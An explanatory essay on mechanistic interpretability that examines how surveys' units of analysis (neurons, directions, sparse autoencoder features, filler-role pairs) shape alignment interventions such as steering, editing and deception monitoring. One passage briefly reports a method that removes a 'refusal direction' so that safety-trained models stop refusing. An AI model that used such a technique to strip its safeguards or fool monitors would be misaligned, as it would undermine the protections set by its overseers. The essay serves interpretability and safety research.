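# How a survey's unit of analysis affects which alignment interventions get pursued

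## Units of analysis and the interventions they allow

Interpretability research studies which quantities inside a trained machine learning model carry which information, and how they combine to produce an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this research that works on the model's internal components themselves, usually by changing them and observing the effects. Much of the motive is safety, because an engineer who can find the component behind a bad behaviour may be able to remove it, monitor it, or train the next model so that the component never forms.

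A study's unit of analysis is the part of a model it takes as its basic object, such as a single number, a whole layer, or a pattern spread across thousands of numbers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of existing research, sorts studies by unit, whereas most earlier surveys sorted them by method. This choice may only affect how the papers are organised, but it may also affect which repairs researchers try. If newcomers learn from a survey to think of models in terms of neurons, they may build tools for neurons and try repairs that act on neurons, and a repair that needs some other unit may never be tested.

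### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each vector as a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which works on one position at a time.

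The layer is the coarsest unit in common use. A neuron is far smaller. It is a single coordinate of an activation vector, though Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for certain coordinates inside the feedforward block. Mueller and colleagues apply it to any coordinate, which is simpler. An attention head is one of several components that work in parallel in an attention block. It assigns weights to the earlier positions in the text, gathers information from the heavily weighted ones, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position.

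A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The field took the idea from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

"Feature" is the hardest of these terms to define. It means a property that the model represents, usually assumed to be represented as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) weighed three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leaned towards the last while admitting that it was slightly circular. The newest large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026),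 requires that a structure in activation space predict when a concept is present, and that tampering with the structure change behaviour related to that concept. Calling something a feature is therefore a claim about what the model represents, whereas researchers can identify a neuron without any theory.

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out a task. The best-known example has two attention heads in different layers. In the text "A B … A", the earlier head marks B as having followed A, and the later head finds that mark and raises the probability that B comes next.

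Any of these units can be a mediator, which is Mueller and colleagues' term for a unit inside the model through which an input affects the output. The term describes a unit's causal role, so a mediator can be any size.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers disagree about using the neuron as a unit of analysis mainly because a single neuron may respond to several concepts, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. They call such a neuron polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that neuroscientists have long known of the same thing in brains, where they call it "mixed selectivity".

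A neuron may respond to two concepts because the model represents them along separate directions that run at an angle to the neurons, so each neuron picks up some of both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this can happen even when the model has enough dimensions to keep every concept separate, because rotating the directions is sufficient. Inside a feedforward block, the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives features some tendency to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with its neurons.

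Superposition, a different cause, occurs when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, because each active feature also registers weakly as others. The interference does little harm when features are sparse (rarely active), since two overlapping features then seldom appear together.

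Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks, which they trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an even smaller example, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Because there are three colours and only two neurons, no rotation can give each colour its own neuron.

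The extent of superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The presence of polysemantic neurons therefore does not prove superposition. The usual metrics are also a problem, because they count a neuron as polysemantic if it is active for both the river bank and the financial bank. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most neurons of this sort encode the written word, and that only a small remainder reflects compressed concepts.

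### The indirect effect

To find out whether a unit matters, researchers reset it and see what happens. First they choose an output measure, for instance the probability of a particular next word. They record it on a normal run. Then they run the same input again, force the mediator to some other value, and record the measure a second time. The indirect effect is the difference:

indirect effect = measure on the normal run − measure after the reset

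A large positive value means that the mediator was raising the measure. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and some other papers subtract in the opposite order, so readers need to check the signs before comparing results. They also need to check the replacement value, which can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the mediator's value on a different input. Mueller and colleagues warn that this choice changes which components appear important.

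### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a model has just two neurons and represents two concepts. Concept A lies along (1, 1)/√2 and concept B along (1, −1)/√2. To make it concrete, let A be flattery of the user, which the engineer wants gone, and let B be formality of tone, where a negative value means a casual tone. On some input A has strength 2 and B has strength 1. The activations are then

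2 × (1, 1)/√2 + 1 × (1, −1)/√2 = (3, 1)/√2 ≈ (2.12, 0.71).

The dot product of the activations with a concept's direction recovers the strength of that concept. This lets us work out what each possible repair does.

| Intervention | Activations afterwards | A | B | Indirect effect on A | Indirect effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.12, 0.71) | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
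| Set neuron 2 to zero | (2.12, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Set both to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove direction A | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Two engineers with the same model can disagree about which repairs are possible because they use different units of analysis. An engineer who works with neurons would rank them by their indirect effect on flattery (A), find neuron 1 on top, and zero it. This leaves a quarter of the flattery and flips the tone (B) from formal to casual. Other values for neuron 1 don't help, because the only one that removes A completely, −0.71, drives B to −1. She could reasonably conclude that she can't remove this model's flattery without changing its tone. Her colleague, who works with directions, subtracts A's share of the activations, which removes the flattery and leaves the tone unchanged.

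The second repair also changes just two neurons, from (2.12, 0.71) to (0.71, −0.71), but the correct new values depend on the input. If B had been 3, they would have been (2.12, −2.12). Subtracting the component along A works for every input, which no fixed setting of the neurons can do.

The example also makes directions look better than they often are, in two ways. First, the colleague knew where A was. Neurons come with the model, but someone has to estimate a direction from data, which introduces error. If her estimate pointed ten degrees too far towards B, removing it would cut B from 1 to about 0.63. Second, A and B are perpendicular, which superposition rules out for at least some features. With the three colours on two neurons, removing the red direction from an activation that contains only green reduces green from 1 to 0.75. The choice of unit makes no difference when a concept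 lies exactly along a neuron, because zeroing the neuron and removing the direction are then the same operation. How much the unit matters therefore depends on the particular model and concept.

Researchers have already used the operation in the last row of the table, though to remove a safety behavior rather than to repair a model. Ferrando and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, treated it as a "refusal direction", and removed it from the output of every component. Models with safety training then stopped refusing.

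### Four kinds of intervention

An alignment intervention is an action meant to make a model safer or more likely to behave as intended. Editing changes the model's stored weights, for example to remove a piece of dangerous knowledge. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, as when the engineer's colleague subtracted direction A. Monitoring reads the activations, often with a small classifier called a probe, and raises an alarm when signs of something like deception appear, without changing the model's behaviour. Training can also be changed, for example by limiting how many neurons can be active at once, so that features are easier to find later.

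### From a survey's category to an intervention

In the proposed account, surveys influence interventions in four steps. A survey sorts the field by a type of unit. Researchers who adopt that type use the search method that fits it. Programmers write software that supports the search. People then try the interventions that act on what the search finds.

Zhang and colleagues' survey is nearly a manual for getting from a unit of analysis to an intervention, though it includes no software. It first defines the "interpretable objects" in a model, then lists methods for locating the objects behind a behaviour, and then methods for manipulating them. It also tags more than 200 papers by the locating and manipulating methods they use.

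The unit of analysis largely determines the search method, because it sets how many candidates there are to check. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 neurons, counting one vector per layer, so a researcher can reset them one at a time and measure each indirect effect. Those neurons can form 2 to the power 131,072 different sets, which is too many to check, and there are infinitely many directions. Finding a direction therefore requires training something, such as a probe on labelled examples or a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions. The search method limits the possible interventions almost as strictly, since researchers can't subtract a direction they haven't found. Software has a less certain influence, which comes from making some work easier. Mueller and colleagues remark that libraries with ready-made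 commands for neurons and attention heads tend to encourage work on those units, which is plausible but hard to measure.

The weak link is the first. Nothing in the arithmetic makes a researcher take her unit from a survey.

A survey followed by a matching intervention is not enough to show that the survey redirected research. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a test for causation that Mueller and colleagues apply to the insides of models. Under this test, an event depends causally on another if it would have happened given the other and would not have happened without it. For surveys, this means researchers tried an intervention after a survey sorted the field by a certain unit, and would not have tried it had the survey sorted the field differently. Lewis later loosened the test to include influence on how or when something happens. That version is fairer here, since a survey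 might bring a line of work forward by a year without being the only thing that could have started it. Useful evidence would include researchers' own accounts of why they changed units, or a shift in one topic after a survey that a similar topic without a survey did not share. A citation is weak evidence, because authors routinely cite surveys as background for work they had already decided to do.

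The rival explanation is that surveys record choices already made. Barez and colleagues give a history that fits this explanation well, in which researchers began with neurons and moved to other units because experiments showed that neurons were polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues expected as much in 2022, when they wrote that superposition, if real, "deeply influences what approaches to interpretability research make sense". By 2023 other groups were training sparse autoencoders on language models, well before the surveys by Mueller and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues appeared in print in 2026. On this account, the survey and the intervention go together because both follow from the same discovery.

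The dates do not entirely settle the matter. Shi and colleagues note that Räuker and colleagues had sorted interpretability methods by part of the network as early as 2023, so not all surveys of this kind came late. A survey could also record one group's choices and lead the next group to treat them as the natural way to see the field, in which case both explanations would hold at different times. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart where a survey's categories favour one unit and the experimental results of the day favour another.

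## The view that the unit determines what can be found

A researcher who resets neurons one at a time will get findings about neurons, whether or not the model's behaviour is organised by neuron. Mueller and colleagues base their survey on this point, concluding that in any study of a model's components, the type of component "will determine what kinds of findings are possible".

Mueller and colleagues think earlier surveys hid the choice of unit, or mediator, by sorting papers by method. Such a survey might list circuit analysis separately from techniques that match parts of a model to concepts a person has proposed. Yet both groups may be studying the same components, in which case they miss the same things. A newcomer also can't learn from the heading "circuit analysis" whether to build the circuit from neurons, attention heads or something larger. Mueller and colleagues therefore sort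 by mediator first and search method second. They posted a first version in 2024, and *Computational Linguistics* published the final one in March 2026.

### Three families of mediator

| Family | Members | Strengths | Weaknesses | Usual search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and submodules | The whole output of a layer, or of its attention or feedforward block | Few candidates; useful for some kinds of editing | Hard to interpret; each carries many concepts | Test every one, or train a probe |
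| Neurons and attention heads | Single units, or sets of them | Finite in number and already part of the model | Often respond to unrelated concepts; sets are too numerous to test | Test every one, or use an approximation |
| Spaces not aligned with neurons | Directions, and subspaces spanned by several directions | Precise and easier to interpret | Infinite in number; the result depends on training and may not reflect the model | Train a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool |

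A whole layer is too coarse a unit for showing where in the layer a concept sits, because everything the model will use later has to pass through it. If a researcher replaces a layer's entire output with its output on a different input, the model behaves as if it had received that input, and she learns nothing about the concept's location within the layer. Layers can still be precise enough for editing, and Meng and colleagues (2022) used them to find and rewrite facts stored in language models.

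Neurons are much finer units, and some have clear roles. Bau and colleagues (2019) found neurons in a translation model that tracked tense, gender and number, and confirmed these roles by changing the neurons' values. Attention heads are fewer, but each outputs a whole vector and nearly always has several functions. When a researcher disables one head, others sometimes take over its functions, which makes the disabled head look unimportant.

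Directions and subspaces avoid the problem of neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature, so someone searching through single neurons would find no good match for most features. This doesn't prove that the model uses those features, since an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations and can find patterns that have no effect on behaviour.

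### Testing every candidate, or training a search

With two neurons, as in the flattery example, a researcher can search exhaustively in two tests, or three if she also resets the pair. If she searches for directions in the same model, every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is a candidate. She could test each whole degree and would find flattery at 45. But each extra dimension multiplies the number of candidates by about 180, so she couldn't search a space of 4,096 dimensions this way. She would have to pick a starting direction and use an optimisation procedure to adjust it step by step until it scores well on some objective.

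An exact search needs a run of the model for every neuron, so researchers often estimate the indirect effect from a slope instead:

estimated effect = slope of the measure with respect to the neuron × (normal value − replacement value)

If the slope is 0.1 and the researcher would reset the neuron from 3 to 0, the estimate is 0.3. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all neurons. The estimate can be badly wrong when the relationship is curved.

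A probe trained on labelled examples may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, so a researcher still needs to intervene on the direction to see whether it affects behaviour. She can also only label concepts she has thought of. Li and colleagues (2023) searched a model that played the board game Othello for a record of which squares held black pieces and which held white. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that the model instead tracked which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was and which belonged to the opponent. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to guess the concepts in advance, but someone then has to work out what each feature means.

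A more demanding technique, alignment search, starts from a full hypothesis about how the model does a task. Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds 13 and 8 by handling the tens, the ones and the carried 1 separately. She trains a rotation of the activation space that puts the carried 1 on its own axis. She then swaps in the value from a sum with no carry, rotates back, and lets the model finish. If her hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 21 to 11. Mueller and colleagues use this kind of change to show why resetting neurons may not be enough, since the carried 1 may be spread over several of them.

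A researcher who tests every member of a finite unit individually may still miss a cause that consists of several members. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that interactions between mediators are probably widespread and distort effects measured one at a time. For example, if either of two attention heads is enough to produce a behaviour, resetting one changes nothing because the other still works. Each head therefore has an indirect effect of zero, although resetting both together would stop the behaviour. Only a search through combinations is sure to account for every interaction, and this is too slow for large models. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads but 523,776 pairs, and redundancy can involve more than two heads.

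### Choosing a unit for a purpose

Mueller and colleagues judge mediators by four criteria. Sparsity means using as little of the model as possible. Generality means explaining behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and selectivity means capturing the behaviour of interest and little else. Faithfulness means matching what the original model does. In the flattery example, zeroing neuron 1 is sparse but not selective, because it also changes the tone. A whole layer tends to do well on generality and badly on sparsity and selectivity. Directions tend to do the opposite, and they may also be less faithful because researchers rely on a trained tool to find them.

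No unit is best on all four criteria, so the recommendation depends on whether the researcher wants to explain a behaviour, test a hypothesis about it, or locate and edit it. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers multiple-choice questions.

Someone deciding whether to deploy the model wants to predict when it will fail, and for that she needs an explanation. If she has no theory but plenty of computing power, the suggested starting point is directions found without labels, for instance by a sparse autoencoder. A fifth criterion also matters here: whether people can understand the unit.

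A scientist who wants to know whether a model represents truthfulness as a separate concept already has a hypothesis. The survey recommends multidimensional subspaces and alignment search for him if he can write pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness. Otherwise, he can settle for a probe. He needs the model to respond to his interventions as the hypothesis predicts, and it matters less whether the unit would make sense to someone without the hypothesis.

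An engineer who only wants to correct particular wrong answers can search every layer or submodule and edit the ones responsible. She should judge the result mainly by how well the corrected model performs, including on inputs unlike those she used for the edit.

Mueller and colleagues don't tell any of these people to begin with neurons or heads. They think these units are often a poor starting point when computing power is ample and the model is realistic. They allow that the units may be enough for locating a behaviour, and that they are useful in small artificial tasks or when a sparse autoencoder would take too much computing power to train.

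The advice on editing is the least certain. Mueller and colleagues say that finer units might give better edits, and they cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the place with the largest causal effect is not always the best place to edit. An engineer can therefore choose a sensible unit, search it thoroughly, and still edit the wrong place.

### An open attempt to steer

Most surveys leave their influence on the field implicit. Mueller and colleagues openly want other researchers to adopt their way of dividing up the field, and hope this will prompt work on better units. They had already announced "an opinionated stance" in the 2024 version of their survey.

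They name several kinds of mediator they would like researchers to pursue. One is a feature that needs more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture because a circle spans two dimensions. Another is a feature that a model represents non-linearly, for example through the length of a vector regardless of its direction.

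Mueller and colleagues also want coarser units that span several layers. A researcher might collect every component with a large effect on whether verbs agree with their subjects, and treat the collection as the model's "syntax region". If resetting this region barely changed the model's answers to questions, the model would probably be relying on shortcuts such as memorised word pairs instead of parsing the sentences. Researchers can trace such a group of connected components by hand, but Mueller and colleagues know of no automatic method that works at scale.

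A last suggestion is to train models so that interpretable features line up with neurons. Searches that take little compute would then work again, but the models would probably have to be much larger or perform worse, because each neuron could no longer help to represent many features.

Experiments also influenced the survey, as its two versions show. In 2024 Mueller and colleagues described sparse autoencoders as a "potentially *editable* interface" to a model's computation. In the corresponding passage of the journal version, they call the interface "human-interpretable", and elsewhere they add that autoencoders may not be the best tool for steering, citing a 2025 comparison. The survey's categories stayed much the same, but its advice about one of them became more cautious.

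### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Mueller and colleagues ask researchers to choose a unit that suits their goal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also want researchers to treat that choice as a hypothesis that the results can overturn. They describe a common error in which a method gives a promising result at one level and the researcher assumes that the model organises the whole behaviour at that level.

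Their remedy is to check the neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to a concept should ask whether other neurons carry it too. One who finds a pattern across many neurons should ask whether a few of them are enough to produce the behaviour. If the engineer who zeroed neuron 1 to remove flattery had checked neuron 2, she would have found that it also carries information about flattery, since it equals (A − B)/√2, where A is flattery and B is formality. She would then have had reason to doubt that a single neuron was the right unit before concluding that the repair was impossible.

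The check can also support using the smaller unit. Hu and colleagues cite Bau and colleagues (2020), who found single neurons with a clear meaning and changed the model's behaviour by manipulating them.

Researchers should then return to the question at the end of the study and ask what stayed the same across conditions. For example, Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which separately trained sparse autoencoders produced different individual features but covered reproducible subspaces. This result would give a researcher reason to switch from features to subspaces, even if every feature had looked convincing on its own.

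Hu and colleagues argue from published cases and a parallel history in neuroscience, so nobody yet knows whether the procedure leads to better repairs. The procedure does help guard against a badly chosen category, because researchers who follow it test the unit regardless of where it came from.

### Fillers and roles

A direction for each concept is not enough when the arrangement of the concepts matters. Suppose a model represented a sentence by summing one vector per word. Addition ignores order, so "the user deceived the assistant" and "the assistant deceived the user" would have the same representation, and a monitor could not use it to identify which party was at fault.

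McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose a unit that keeps track of arrangement. It pairs a filler, such as a word, with a role, such as "subject". To combine them, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, and then adds up the results for all the pairs. In the simplest case, let the letter A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

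CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

Without the roles, both strings would come out as 4. In a real network, a further linear transformation can mix these numbers, so no individual neuron has to represent a letter or a position.

To test the idea, the researchers use a method they call DISCOVER. They choose a set of fillers and roles and fit this kind of formula to a model's activations. They then replace the activations with the formula's output and check whether the model still answers correctly. They tried this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its original accuracy.

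Ordinary directions could serve the same purpose if the model had one for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some pairs while fitting the formula. If the pairs were unrelated, the others would give no information about the missing ones, and the best possible accuracy with three missing pairs would be one in six. DISCOVER did substantially better than such a baseline on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This suggests that the model builds most of its pairs from reusable parts.

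The new unit also allows a new intervention. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" in its old role and added it in a new one. GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was about 90%. When the researchers changed only the activations at the edited word, swapping one word for another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role became much less successful. Information about structure is apparently spread over many positions in the text, so a study confined to one position could identify the words and miss how they fit together.

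These results strongly support the claim that a study's unit of analysis limits what it can find, but they come from short, regular inputs whose roles people could specify in advance. A good fit also shows only that the chosen roles are sufficient to reproduce the activations, and a simpler set might fit equally well. McCoy and colleagues did not test a safety repair or a monitor for deception.

### From one study to a whole field

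McCoy and colleagues, citing Mueller and colleagues, warn that an analysis built on wrong assumptions about a network's units "will be doomed". That may be true of one analysis, but a field runs many at once. If one group tests neurons and another trains sparse autoencoders, the second can find what the first missed. A survey whose headings leave out a unit would limit the field only if it kept nearly everyone from trying that unit.

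The filler-role work is a poor example of such an influence, despite the citation, because its main developers were already working on the idea. McCoy and colleagues introduced DISCOVER in 2019, and Smolensky, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, published the underlying mathematics in 1990. Mueller and colleagues also don't include filler-role pairs among the new mediators they request. A different survey, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), had drawn attention to this area and warned that steering could go wrong if researchers ignored how models combine features.

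Shared vocabulary is no better as evidence. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ends with the question of what counts as a "canonical causal mediator", which sounds like the survey's central question. But "mediator" is an older term from the study of causation, and Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models in 2020.

Sorting by unit and sorting by method also differ less if the unit largely determines the search method. For example, someone reading a chapter on sparse autoencoders already learns to look for directions. Sorting by unit adds most where one method can work on several units, as circuit analysis can.

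The pairing between units and methods can also change. Mueller and colleagues consider subspaces of several dimensions useful mainly for testing hypotheses, because finding them usually requires a hypothesis and carefully matched inputs. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports a way to find them with neither, and proposes them as better building blocks for circuits. The method starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, which is probably too coarse for a simple variable such as sentiment. Still, it lets researchers look for subspaces without starting from a hypothesis, which the survey's recommendations would have discouraged.

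Headings might have more effect on an individual newcomer, particularly one who follows the advice for her goal and stops there. An engineer who wanted to remove flattery would read that editing can start with whole layers. If editing a layer worked tolerably well, she might never look for the direction that would have let her remove the flattery without changing the tone. This would hold back the field only if many engineers made the same choice and few of them did the checks on other units that Hu and colleagues recommend.

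## The view that features are the natural unit

Many people in mechanistic interpretability have held that neural networks have basic parts and that these parts are features. If they are right, sorting research by feature follows from a discovery about networks, just as chemists sort matter by element because matter consists of elements. We would then expect researchers to build their tools around features too. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known statement of this view, and Barez and colleagues trace the "Circuits" research programme back to it.

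### Three claims about networks

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks, which they call universality.

Olah and colleagues modelled this list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also said they meant their own claims both as facts about networks and as advice on "how it's useful to understand them", so by their own account the view was partly a framing from the start.

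The researchers gave detailed evidence for the first claim. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated an image, one such neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original.

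For the second claim, they traced how a car-detecting neuron responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. But in the next layer, the network spread the car feature across several neurons that mainly detected dogs, an early example of superposition. Such mixed neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. This is why the first claim is stated in terms of directions, although most of the essay's examples are neurons.

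Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several image networks, and they called this evidence for universality "anecdotal". If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every new model, but if it is mostly false, they would have to start again with each model that matters.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

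A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks automatically for directions that single neurons don't reveal. Researchers first run a model on a large body of text and collect its activation vectors at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The encoder then turns each vector into a list of strengths, one for every direction in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

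strengths = ReLU(encoder weights × activations + encoder bias)

rebuilt activations = decoder weights × strengths + decoder bias

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

loss = (distance between original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × sum of strengths

The first term rewards accuracy. The second, the sparsity penalty, discourages using many directions at once. The researcher sets the balance between the two by choosing λ.

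In the flattery example, the activations were (2.12, 0.71). Suppose an SAE has learned three directions, with flattery at (0.71, 0.71), formality at (0.71, −0.71) and casualness at (−0.71, 0.71). Formality and casualness need separate directions because strengths can't be negative. With biases of zero, the encoder computes 2, 1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into strengths of 2, 1 and 0. The decoder rebuilds the activations exactly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Leaving out formality would reduce the penalty to 0.2 but add an error of 1, raising the loss to 1.2.

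The penalty also pushes all strengths slightly below their correct values. A popular variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each token, for instance 64. Real dictionaries have tens of thousands of directions or more, far more than the one in this example.

Researchers hope that the simplest accurate description of the activations will use the same features as the model. But the loss does not measure meaning, so they still have to label each direction.

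Researchers usually use language models to label SAE features. One model reads passages on which a feature is highly active and writes a label, such as "words about rugby". A second model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and the accuracy of its predictions becomes the label's score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how this score can be misleading. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of new passages will probably mention neither, so a model given the label "Socrates" will correctly predict that the feature never fires, and the label will get a perfect score even though it leaves out Los Angeles. Zhang and Wang's own test gives the second model three passages with low, medium and high activation and asks it to put them in order. Random guessing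 would get the order right one time in six.

### Circuits made of features

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't show how features in one layer produce features in the next. A transcoder helps with this. It resembles an SAE, but it takes a feedforward block's input and is trained to reproduce the block's output. Researchers can then substitute the transcoder's features for the block's neurons and trace the connections between features.

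In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. They trained these at Anthropic for a small 18-layer model and, with up to 30 million features, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing all of a model's feedforward blocks with these transcoders gives a "replacement model". On test prompts that the 18-layer model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, its best replacement model chose the same next token as the original half the time.

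To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the possible outputs. Each connection has a number:

effect of one feature on another = strength of the first × weight between them

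A feature with strength 2 adds 0.6 to the next feature's input through a connection with a weight of 0.3. Even short prompts can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and produced "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each ran through features that promoted the first letter of its word to features that promoted "DAG" as a whole. "National" had little direct effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influenced what the attention heads attended to, which the graph can't show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

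An exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the graph and the model reach the answer in the same way. The researchers tested this by changing features in the original model. Other features and the output mostly responded as the graph predicted.

### Tools and interventions built on features

The view led to a good deal of practical work. Neuronpedia, a public website, has pages for many SAE features, each showing the passages that activate the feature and the tokens it makes more likely. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs of open models, and Anthropic released it. The library also lets users set a transcoder feature to any value and observe the change in output, so they can use the same tool to find a feature and to steer with it. EleutherAI, a research group, released a second library, and the company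 Goodfire built a version for its own use. In a joint account of this work, researchers at five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, count more than 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia alone.

Feature-level repairs followed too. In SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues published in 2024, a person removes bias from a classifier by switching off SAE features that the classifier should not rely on.

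The most ambitious use of features would be to audit a whole model. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With a complete list, an auditor could in principle check whether anything in the model corresponds to lying. An audit requires much more of features than steering does. To steer a model, an engineer needs only one direction that works, and she can test it directly. A monitor must also fire every time the behaviour occurs, and an audit must cover everything in the model.

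This history is weak evidence about the influence of surveys, because *Zoom In* was an essay by people presenting their own research programme. The tools also depend on features less than one might expect. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the rest of their procedure still gives useful results with ordinary neurons as nodes.

### Are SAE features the basic parts?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made the main objection in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be divided further). Some researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find such a set. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs with different dictionary sizes.

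The first method, stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations more accurately, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it reconstructs them less accurately, the feature duplicated information already there. The researchers used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

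Small SAEs have incomplete dictionaries of features. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Adding those 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and without it the smaller SAE was markedly less accurate on text where it was active.

A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because its features often combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can learn each colour and shape separately and use two features for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can learn every combination and use one feature at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

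To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and represented each of 49,152 GPT-2 features as a combination of about four of its own. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

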